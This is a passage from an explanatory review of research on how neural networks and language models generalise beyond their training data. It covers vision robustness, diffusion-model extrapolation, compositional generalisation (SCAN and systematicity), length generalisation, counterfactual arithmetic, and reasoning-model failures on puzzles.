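Other comparisons between people and networks also depend on the task. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, people identified objects by shape in 87 per cent of trials when shape and texture conflicted, against 35 per cent for five leading networks. However, the experimenters told only the people which cue to use. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* found that recent image transformers and CoCa, a network trained on images with text, matched or exceeded human accuracy.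 High accuracy on one set of images doesn't imply that a network uses shape as people do.

A test with broken outlines gives more direct evidence about training data. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on fragmented drawings of objects from 12 categories. An earlier paper by the same group, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), reports that most of the networks did little better than chance. Only those trained on about five billion images, far more separate pictures than a person sees, began to approach human performance. People found fragments easier to combine when the fragments pointed along the outline. Networks with larger training sets shared this preference more strongly, so it may come from experience rather than a built-in mechanism.

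People also use knowledge that images alone may not supply. *Visual Categorization* (Binxu Wang, 2026) discusses monkeys that learned to sort pictures by rules. The monkeys generalised rules such as "animate or inanimate" to new pictures but failed on categories that depend on human culture. In this they behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. For categories that depend on culture, broader data may have to include language as well as more photographs.

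### Separating size from data

Larger models usually train on more data, so most comparisons between published networks make it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of data. The image part of the largest CLIP network has about 300 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as ResNet-101, and trained on about 300 times as many images. D'Amour and colleagues likewise compared ResNet-50 with a larger network that had trained on far more images.

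The evidence so far favours broader data as the source of effective robustness. ImageNet networks of very different sizes lie near one line, and Fang and colleagues changed robustness by changing the training images. Size can still matter because a larger network can move up the line, becoming more accurate on shifted images, and a small one may be unable to learn everything in a broad collection. *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (Zhouluo, 2026) found that more CIFAR images improved accuracy consistently while more complex models did not, but it tested them only on familiar data.

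Image-generating networks allow a cleaner comparison. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained such models from scratch on simple images of 64 by 64 pixels. In one task, a model received a radius as a number and had to draw a circle of that size. It trained on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels and was tested on radii of 1 to 4 and 21 to 30.

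They repeated this for position, rotation and the number of objects, then made the model about 14 times larger, from 22 million to 306 million parameters, with the same training data. The table compares accuracy outside the training range with that of a simple rule that always draws the nearest value from training.

| Skill | Values in training | Nearest-value rule | 22 million parameters | 306 million parameters |
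|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 7.1% | 51.5% | 44.5% |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre, across and down | 0% | 29.7% | 42.5% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 11.2% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 0% | 52.5% | 72.1% |

Both models got every training value right. The smaller one was also 96.8 per cent accurate on sizes between the training values, and it extrapolated better than the nearest-value rule on every skill. The larger one had higher averages for position and count but lower averages for size and rotation. With only three training runs per model for position and count, even a gain of 20 points in count is smaller than the uncertainty in the difference. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that the larger model extrapolates better, though it cannot rule out a moderate gain.

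More examples from the same range didn't help either. When Sethi and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images, accuracy outside the range changed no more than it would between runs. Moving the range clearly changed which sizes a model could draw. A model trained on radii from 5 to 20 could draw circles with radii from 3 to 24, while one trained on radii from 11 to 26 could draw them from 7 to at least 32. The second model could therefore draw a circle of radius 28, a size neither had seen, but the first could not, however many images it was trained on. For combinations of colours and shapes, too, training on more distinct pairings helped, but adding more pictures of the same pairings did not.

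The form of the input mattered at least as much as the number of parameters. In the default design, the model multiplies the requested radius by learned weights, so larger requests give steadily larger inputs. With two standard ways of encoding the radius as waves, accuracy outside the training range fell from 51.5 per cent to below 10 per cent. When a separate text network encoded a sentence stating the radius, accuracy fell to zero outside the range and to 13.3 per cent between the training values. Entering the radius as a plain number gives the model an inductive bias that more images from the same range don't supply.

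The random seed also affected the results. Sethi and colleagues trained the smaller rotation model ten times with different seeds. All ten runs had almost identical errors inside the training range. Outside it, four drew the arrow within 2 degrees of the requested angle on average, while three were off by more than 40 degrees on average and failed almost completely near 0°, the angle farthest from the training range. This is an example of underspecification in which the experimenters know exactly what data each run was trained on.

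Failure on one property could also reduce accuracy on others. In a model trained on size, position, shape and colour together, asking for a position outside the training range lowered shape accuracy from 100 to 32 per cent, even though the requested shapes had appeared in training. Colour accuracy was unaffected.

Those models were small and the pictures artificial, so Sethi and colleagues also tested eight published text-to-image models. The best, FLUX.2 klein, put a red circle in the requested part of the picture 89.4 per cent of the time, against 11.5 per cent for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The models differ in size, data and design, so nobody can attribute the improvement to any one of these. None of the eight did better than chance at drawing a circle of the requested size. When the requested diameter increased by a tenth of the picture's width, the diameter of the drawn circles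 increased by less than a hundredth of that width.

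## Can networks recombine familiar parts and solve longer problems?

Sethi and colleagues found that image generators were better at drawing new pairings of colour and shape when trained on more distinct pairings. People seem to need far fewer examples. Someone who knows giraffes and the colour purple can picture a purple giraffe without having seen one. Long before anyone could train large neural networks, philosophers and psychologists were arguing about whether networks can do the same.

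### The systematicity argument

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were a poor model of the mind because human thought is systematic. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog". This is easy to explain if thinking consists of operations on symbols, because both sentences combine the same symbols by the same rules. A network, they argued, could just as well learn one sentence without the other, so if the mind were such a network, it would be a coincidence that people who understand one also understand the other. They added that a network that did contain symbols and rules for combining them would only be one way of building a symbol system, not an alternative to one.

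*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Rish, 2023) describes a related argument from productivity. People understand sentences they have never met, so they must work out the meaning from the words and the structure. The survey notes that this supports only the claim that language is mostly compositional, because idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions that speakers have to memorise.

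Paul Smolensky answered Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1990 with a way of storing sentence structure in a list of numbers. Adding the lists for "dog" and "cat" loses who chased whom. If "dog" is (1, 2) and "cat" is (3, 1), the sum is (4, 3) whichever animal did the chasing. Smolensky's method first multiplies each word's list by each number in its role's list. If the chaser is (1, 0) and the chased is (0, 1), "dog" as chaser becomes (1, 2, 0, 0) and "cat" as chased becomes (0, 0, 3, 1). Adding these gives (1, 2, 3, 1), while "cat chased dog" gives (3, 1, 1, 2).

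Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that this shows only that a network can be systematic, which doesn't explain why people always are. That is a fair point about theories of the mind, but someone who wants to use a network will care more about whether ordinary training makes it systematic.

### SCAN and practice at combining

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built SCAN in 2018 to test this. In SCAN, a network translates commands into sequences of actions, so "walk left and jump twice" becomes LTURN WALK JUMP JUMP. They tested recurrent networks, which read and write one word at a time. After training on a random 80 per cent of about 20,000 commands, these networks got over 99 per cent of the rest right.

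Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on all kinds of commands with the other verbs, such as "run twice". As Lin and colleagues recount, the networks failed to work out "jump twice". The best got about 1 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. When the experimenters instead showed networks "turn left" only by itself, accuracy on the new "turn left" commands was about 90 per cent. These networks had already produced the action LTURN in many sequences, because it is also part of the answer to commands such as "walk left", whereas the earlier networks had produced JUMP only by itself.

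Pretraining on ordinary text removes much of this failure. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) found that when a single word was held out like this, pretrained models did about as well as architectures designed with SCAN in mind. A pretrained model has presumably already learned that "jump" behaves like "walk" and "run".

In 2023, Lake and Baroni got a small standard transformer to pass the "jump" test by training it with a different method, which they called meta-learning for compositionality. They gave it about 100,000 puzzles, each with its own invented language. In one puzzle, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green circle, and "fep" an instruction to repeat the previous word's circle three times. The network received a few worked examples in its input and had to translate new phrases such as "wif fep". When they tested it on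 languages it had not seen, with its parameters fixed, it gave the right answer about as often as people did, roughly four times in five.

This training gave the network practice at combining familiar parts. Every puzzle had a different vocabulary, but the answers always followed from word meanings and rules of similar kinds. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni kept changing which word meant which action, so the network could not memorise what "jump" meant and had to get its meaning from the examples. It then made mistakes on fewer than 1 per cent of the new "jump" commands. The network evidently needed no built-in symbols to do this. However, its architecture did not guarantee the result, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about explanation still applies. The network also failed on every command whose answer was longer than those in training.

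### When larger networks combine better

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether size alone can do the job for a plain perceptron, with no special architecture. They built a family of artificial tasks from M modules, each of which is a matrix of weights Θₖ. A task uses up to K modules, each at a strength zₖ between 0.5 and 1, and the correct output for an input x is

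y = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖx),

where Ω is the same for every task. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three. The perceptron receives x and a description of the task, and must produce y for tasks that the experimenters held out of training.

Redhardt and colleagues found that, given enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better on held-out tasks. They tried six ways of describing a task, including sentences and worked examples, and large enough networks reached an R² of at least 0.95 with all six. The number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

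They also prove that a perceptron can approximate the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M. Going from 16 modules to 100 multiplies the possible sets of three by almost 290, but this solution needs only about six times as many neurons for the modules. A network that memorised every combination would have to grow far faster. If training favours simple functions, it should favour the general solution more strongly as the family grows. However, the proof shows only that such a solution exists, and nobody has proved that gradient descent will find it.

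Larger networks did no better when the training tasks covered the family poorly. Good coverage requires that every module appears in training and that no group of modules appears only with one another. For example, a hidden rule might assign a number to each colour and each shape, then add the two. In training, red and blue appear only with squares and circles, while green and yellow appear only with triangles and stars. Raising the numbers for red and blue by 1 and lowering those for squares and circles by 1 changes no training answer, but it changes the answer for a red triangle. Redhardt and colleagues also found that accuracy fell noticeably when a few modules were rare in training.

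### Variety and quantity

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the variety of training images separately from their number. They trained ResNet-50 to recognise two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. In one test, each property had three possible values, and each value appeared in training with only one value of the other property, so every red object might be a heart, for example. Even after they quadrupled the number of training images, to between 30,000 and 120,000 depending on the collection, accuracy was 60 to 80 per cent lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones.

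That result was almost inevitable. With k = 1, colour and shape always change together, as fever and cough did at the first clinic, so the images don't show which property either label refers to. The experiments that varied k are more informative. When networks trained on a quarter to three-quarters of the combinations, they got 60 to 80 per cent of the unseen ones right. When they trained on more than three-quarters, accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on most of the image collections. These figures overstate the networks' accuracy, because Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its score on the test itself.

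In theory, a network could learn from far fewer combinations. Suppose its internal numbers for an image are the sum of one list for the colour and another for the shape. The list for a red triangle is the list for a red circle, minus the list for a blue circle, plus the list for a blue triangle. Uselis and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, two combinations for each value, such as a colour or shape, are enough for a simple classifier to recognise all the others. The combinations must also be connected through shared values, because in the example of red triangles every colour appears with two shapes and the answer is still undetermined. The trained networks developed this additive structure only after seeing most of the combinations. CLIP and other pretrained networks had some of this structure and did better than networks that started from random parameters, but they too improved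 with more varied combinations.

A richer vocabulary brought a similar benefit in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), in which a simulated robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robot always practised a third of the possible commands. It carried out 85.1 per cent of the unpractised commands when there were 180 possible commands, but only 29 per cent when there were 48. With the smaller vocabulary it also practised 16 commands instead of 60, so the variety of words and the number of practised commands both changed.

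### Why larger language models sometimes gained nothing

*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) found a less favourable pattern in pretrained language models. The models had to translate questions into formal queries. For example, a question about the length of the longest river in a state becomes a query that finds the state's rivers, picks the longest and returns its length. The study compared Google's T5 and PaLM models at several sizes, using three ways of adapting them to the task.

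Fine-tuning changes all the parameters. Prompt tuning trains only a short list of numbers placed before each question. In-context learning trains nothing and puts similar solved questions in the prompt. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and largest models. The figures for new combinations are averages over three versions of each test.

| Method and model sizes | New combinations, GeoQuery | New combinations, CFQ | Longer answers, GeoQuery |
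|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, T5, 60 million to 11 billion | 68.3% to 67.6% | 27.8% to 36.7% | 40.3% to 38.5% |
| Fine-tuning, PaLM, 8 to 62 billion | 69.6% to 72.7% | 34.0% to 53.4% | 43.6% to 44.2% |
| Prompt tuning, T5, 60 million to 11 billion | 55.0% to 81.2% | 0% to 38.1% | 32.1% to 41.5% |
| In-context learning, PaLM, 8 to 540 billion | 42.5% to 63.6% | 1.0% to 8.4% | 28.8% to 57.9% |

On GeoQuery, a fine-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters combined familiar parts no better than one with 60 million. When the same models were prompt-tuned instead, scores rose by 26 points from the smallest to the largest. In-context learning also improved steadily with size, but the largest PaLM still scored below the smallest fine-tuned T5 on new combinations. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little.

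The mistakes suggest that larger fine-tuned models relied more on familiar patterns in the answers. In one test, the training data contained many calendar requests but few that also involved the company's staff directory. Given a request for a meeting "with my team", the smallest T5 correctly looked up the team's members. The largest used only calendar functions, creating an event titled "Team Meeting". On one version of GeoQuery, 72 per cent of the largest T5's errors contained a three-symbol sequence that was more common in training than the correct one.

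The amount of training data explains part of the difference from Redhardt and colleagues' result. Their perceptrons trained on a steady stream of new examples from many combinations of modules. GeoQuery has only 440 training questions, which a large fine-tuned model can fit without learning the intended rule. On CFQ, which has about 96,000, larger fine-tuned models did perform better. When Qiu and colleagues cut CFQ to 1,000 training questions, accuracy dropped sharply, and larger T5 models did worse even on familiar kinds of question.

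More data doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) found that extra training examples kept reducing errors on new combinations, but these combinations remained difficult at every training size they tried. The method of adaptation also matters, since prompt tuning and fine-tuning used the same 440 questions. Prompt tuning changes very little of the model and probably preserves more of what the model learned about combining words in pretraining.

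Probably, a larger network makes better use of training data that determine how the parts combine, but cannot compensate for data that don't. In artificial tasks, experimenters can check whether the data determine this. For real text and images, nobody knows the full set of parts, and many combinations are missing. Uselis and colleagues note that even LAION's 400 million captioned images contain few or no examples of many ordinary pairings, such as "melted apple".

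Whether a network can handle new combinations also depends on how the task combines the parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analyse networks in which training changes only the last layer, which is also a good approximation to some very wide networks. When such a network gets a new pair of familiar items, x and y, its output can only be a sum f(x) + g(y), with one number for each item. It therefore can't learn to judge whether the two items belong to the same group. Let a and b be in one group and c and d in another. The sums f(a) + g(b) and f(c) + g(d) should be positive, for "same", while f(a) + g(d) and f(c) + g(b) should be negative, for "different". But the first two sums add up to the same total as the last two, and that total can't be both positive and negative. Adding neurons to the fixed layers doesn't help.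 A network whose earlier layers also learn can escape this restriction, but isn't guaranteed to.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found that networks can fail on additive tasks too. A network may store some of each training answer under the whole combination instead of under its parts. That portion is missing for a new combination, so the network answers incorrectly even though it has learned the right rule. They report that deep networks for images behaved as the theory predicts.

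### Why a longer sum is harder

A network that can combine familiar parts can still fail on longer problems, as Lake and Baroni's network did on longer commands. For example, if a sum of two 20-digit numbers is written with a plus sign between them, digits in matching places are always 21 characters apart. A transformer can get every such sum right by learning to look 21 characters back, but this fails on 40-digit numbers, where the distance is 41. Training on sums of many lengths up to 20 digits stops the network from relying on a single distance, but it could still learn a separate distance for each length. It also has no experience of the codes that mark the later positions in longer sums.

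Carrying also makes long additions difficult. When 1 is added to a number made of forty 9s, the first digit of the answer depends on every digit of that number. A transformer that writes the answer from left to right has to work out all the carries in a fixed number of layers before it writes anything. Writing the last digit first is easier, because each step then needs only two digits and one carry.

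In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a general account of when transformers generalise to inputs longer than those they were trained on. They use RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations resemble what a transformer's layers can easily do. They conjecture that a transformer will tend to generalise in this way if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs.

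Copying a string is an example. If no letter appears twice, a short program works at any length. It finds the letter just written in the original string, then writes the one that follows it. If letters repeat, "the letter after A" may have several answers, so the program has to keep track of positions. In experiments, transformers could copy strings longer than those they were trained on when no letter repeated, but failed when letters did. They also failed at ordinary addition, but did much better when the experimenters labelled each digit with its place and had the network write the last digit first, which makes the program shorter. The evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch, and the conjecture remains unproven. It would explain why adding parameters may not help, since if a program that works only up to 20 digits is the simpler one, a larger network may learn it too.

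The T5 and PaLM results in the table fit this only loosely. Fine-tuning larger models gave no clear gain on longer GeoQuery answers, and the larger T5 models produced shorter answers on average. In-context learning improved from 28.8 to 57.9 per cent, but the answers were longer only than those in the prompt's solved examples. PaLM's pretraining had included much longer passages, so these lengths were not new to it.

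### New maps and longer routes

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the shortest path between points on a map, then tested them separately on new maps and on longer routes. The models did well on maps they had not seen, but consistently failed when routes were longer than those in training. A test on new maps alone would have suggested that the models had learned to plan routes in general.

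Tong and colleagues attribute the failure to "recursive instability". A repeated procedure can break down simply because small errors add up. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 82 per cent of 20-step routes but only 37 per cent of 100-step ones. The range of cases in the training data limited what the models could do, and reinforcement learning made training more stable without raising that limit. Extra computation at test time improved performance, but the models still failed on the longer routes.

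Training on written-out steps can help with some unfamiliar problems. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, trained language models on tasks composed of several smaller ones. Models trained only on questions and final answers were almost perfect on familiar cases, but their accuracy collapsed on unfamiliar ones, even after more than ten million examples. Models trained on worked solutions generalised better, and better still when the steps were finer. They also matched the performance of answer-only models with up to 80 per cent less data.

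A worked solution breaks an unfamiliar problem into steps that may each be familiar. When adding two numbers, for example, it can show the carry at every digit, which the network would otherwise have to infer from the answer. But someone has to supply the steps or a way to check them, and the model has to apply the steps reliably many times, which the route-planning models failed to do.

### Programs unlike those in training

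In most tests, it is hard to say how far a new problem is from the training data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) made this distance measurable by listing millions of short arithmetic programs, each with at most six operations such as addition, sine and square root. A transformer received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a program that turned each input into its output. The researchers measured the distance between programs by the structure of their code and, separately, by the shape of the curve they produce. For instance, x + x and 2 × x have different code but the same curve.

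Models trained on programs that varied in both code and behaviour solved about 19 per cent of unfamiliar problems at the first attempt, compared with about 10 per cent for models trained on programs that varied in only one of these. In another experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained models on programs from the 80 per cent nearest the centre of the collection and tested them on the outlying 20 per cent. When the code had an unfamiliar structure, performance fell by more than 30 per cent. Programs far from the centre may be harder to write whatever the training, which could explain some of this drop.

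Generalisation improved only in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, the same pattern that Udandarao and colleagues found between accuracy on a concept and its frequency in training. Voigt and colleagues conclude that transformers should be combined with search, in which a system generates many programs, runs them and keeps those that produce the right outputs. Search suits programming because anyone can check a program against the examples without knowing the answer in advance. It can find a program to which the network assigns a low probability, provided the network generates it at least once.

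## How do language models fare when familiar tasks are altered?

Voigt and colleagues could measure how unfamiliar each program was because they had listed the whole collection themselves. Outsiders cannot do this for a commercial language model, because its training text is largely unpublished. Researchers therefore take a task that a model does well and change its usual details, such as the number system or the quantities in a story, while keeping the reasoning the same. The model should do almost as well as before if it has learned a general method, and much worse if it relies on familiar pairings of question and answer.

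### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered eleven tasks in this way. One was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. In 27 + 62, the 7 and 2 make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The 2, 6 and carried 1 also make nine, so the answer is 100. In base 10, this sum is 25 + 56 = 81. The procedure is the one children learn for base 10, except that we carry at nine instead of ten.

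GPT-4 got over 95 per cent of sums right in base 10 but under 20 per cent in base 9, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*. Other tasks included running Python programs with list positions counted from one instead of zero, and placing chords on a retuned guitar. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did consistently worse on the altered versions, though mostly better than chance. Having the models write out their reasoning or showing them solved examples generally helped but did not close the gap.

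A model could also fail because it had not understood the changed rule, so Wu and colleagues asked an easier question about each rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. The models usually answered correctly. People also find base 9 harder, so a small drop would prove little, but GPT-4's drop of more than 75 points suggests that much of its skill at addition was specific to base 10.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that the base-9 task only requires a model to apply a stated change, while other "what if" questions require it to infer something first. Suppose a taxi charges a fixed fee plus £2 a kilometre, and a ride of 4 kilometres cost £11. To find what 6 kilometres would have cost, one must first work out that the fixed fee is £3, then add £12 for the distance to get £15. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1 per cent when it only had to apply a change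 and 68.6 per cent when it also had to infer a hidden quantity. For the Qwen2.5 models, accuracy on the problems that also required inference rose from 9 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.1 per cent at 32 billion, and was the same at 72 billion.

*Semantic Deception* (2025) describes a later arithmetic failure, in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 correctly decoded a disguised question as 34825 + 6071 but answered 9496 instead of 40896. This single case doesn't show how often o3 made such mistakes.

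### What the training text supplies

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, which may explain why unusual versions of a task are harder. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that accuracy would depend on how common a task is and how probable its answer is as text, even when a fixed rule determines the answer. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows some of the GPT-4 results.

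| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable version | Accuracy, less probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | the correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | the correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | the variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher | the sentence to encode | 21% | 11% |

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, though neither is harder to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not planned from the beginning when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

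An answer like this is fluent because the model combines the evidence in the cipher with its expectations about ordinary text. Suppose the coded letters favour the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but ordinary text favours the wrong word by 100 to 1. Together, they favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. In a 2024 follow-up, the same researchers found that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better on rare versions of these tasks, but was still more accurate when the right answer was probable text.

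Models can also learn methods from their training text that work on new problems. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of five million pretraining documents had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions, they usually did not. Many of these documents described a procedure in words, formulas or code, and the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type with different numbers.

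This is good evidence against the view that models only look up answers. It is also compatible with what McCoy and colleagues found, because a procedure learned from documents about base 10 may not carry over to base 9. But the five million documents were a small sample of the pretraining text, so an answer could have been in a document that Ruis and colleagues did not examine.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

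Changing the number system may make a task harder, but a word problem can be given new quantities without becoming harder. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) replaced the names and numbers in school word problems. Many models scored lower, and adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent. However, in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B coped well with the new names and numbers.

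Nezhurina and colleagues found much larger failures with an easier problem, which gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because she is his sister too. The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and gave each one to the models at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. This can't be luck, since a model with an even chance on every attempt would get all 30 right in only about one in a billion runs of 30.

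GPT-4o did best, averaging 59 per cent. GPT-4 averaged 48 per cent, most models did worse than that, and several never answered correctly. The models had little trouble with control questions about the same families, such as how many girls there are in total, even though the answer to that question is also M + 1. They could therefore handle the family relations and the addition, but did not reliably recognise that the original question required them.

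Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved all four versions but failed when the story included both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem had leaked into its training data. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original problem, its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100 per cent on most versions but remained poor on the one with Alice and Bob, which shows that a leak could produce this pattern. But the problem became public only in May 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June, so any leak must have happened late in training.

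Nezhurina and colleagues tested models trained to write out long reasoning on a newer problem about male and female friends. The table compares the models' scores on this problem with their scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and a standard set of harder school problems (MATH-500).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
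| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | 41.7% | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 10.7% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

These models did much better than ordinary ones, but most still varied widely between versions of the problem. Larger reasoning models scored higher on average. But the models in the first and last rows are both versions of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, so the gap between them must come from their training, not their size.

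OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 per cent on problems of this kind, and their scores varied little. Their training data are secret, so Nezhurina and colleagues cannot rule out that the models were trained on similar problems. They also acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse. The models they tested date from mid-2025 or before, so models of late 2026 may not fail in the same way.

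### Two operations on strings of letters

When researchers train a model from scratch, they know what it has seen. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* takes this approach, using two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later, turning ABCD into NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving BCDA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. This written working is called a chain of thought.

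The models made no errors on familiar pairs of operations. When training contained every pair except "move, then move again", they solved only 0.01 per cent of the problems that used the missing pair. They always wrote the correct intermediate string, such as BCDA for ABCD, but then almost always gave a wrong final answer instead of CDAB, apparently because they applied the second step of a familiar pair.

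In another test, models trained on the two different operations in one order had to apply them in the other. They always wrote the wrong intermediate string but gave the right final answer. Both orders produce the same result, for example turning ABCD into OPQN, so a model that followed the order it knew would still answer correctly. In these tests, either the working or the answer could be right while the other was wrong.

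Models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters failed in similar ways, so an almost 50,000-fold increase in size did not make up for the missing pair. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same kind of task. But including the missing pair in about 1.5 of every 10,000 training examples was enough for a model to learn it quickly.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* concludes that such reasoning works only near the training distribution, whatever the model's size. The paper supports this with a theorem, according to which the error on new data is at most

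training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n),

where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and Δ measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap.

As stated, the bound cannot be right for a trained network. The network that memorised 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels had no training error, and Δ was 0, so the bound implies an error of at most about 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Its actual error was about 90 per cent. The bound holds if error on held-out data replaces training error, but it still does not predict failure. For a pair of operations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so any result is consistent with it.

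The experiments are more informative than the theorem, but they don't show that large commercial models must fail in the same way. Training on only two operations does little to make a model learn them as parts it can recombine. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks did recombine parts when their training covered many combinations. A commercial model's pretraining text includes thousands of procedures in many combinations. This variety, more than the number of parameters, makes it risky to extend results from small models to large ones.

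### Harder, combined and unconventional mathematics

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests larger models on three kinds of generalisation in mathematics, using 40 programs that generate problems and compute the answers.

In exploratory generalisation, the method stays the same but the problem grows. A model might learn to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon and then have to count those in a 12-sided figure.

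Compositional generalisation requires a model to combine two skills it learned separately. For example, a model trained on greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1.

Transformative generalisation requires giving up a familiar method. In training, a model counts the words it can make from a few letters by going through the cases one by one. In the test, it must count the words of length n that it can make from n − 1 copies each of three letters. It is easier to start from all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that would need n copies of one letter. For n = 10, that gives 59,046.

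Sun and colleagues first gave DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini increasingly complex problems, and accuracy fell from near 100 per cent towards zero. This might be because the models' reasoning failed or merely because the calculations became longer. Researchers had already debated the same question about models' performance on puzzles.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) started that argument with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond some size, even when the prompt gave them the method.

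Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the largest puzzles needed more output than the models could produce. A Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, for example, takes at least 32,767 moves. Models did well on the puzzle when he asked for a program that prints the moves instead of the moves themselves. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study he criticised also had no solution.

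These objections hold for the largest puzzles, but models already failed at around ten disks, when the 1,023 moves would have fitted in their output. They may still have known the method, because a model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. The puzzles therefore show that the models could not reliably carry out a long procedure, but are weaker evidence about whether they understood it.

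Sun and colleagues checked that their typical problems fitted within the output limits, but accuracy still fell. Models made some errors on complex problems by avoiding tedious calculations, and others by finding the right answer early and then wrongly correcting it. Output limits are an even weaker explanation for errors on the problem of Alice's brother, which takes a single addition.

### What reinforcement learning adds

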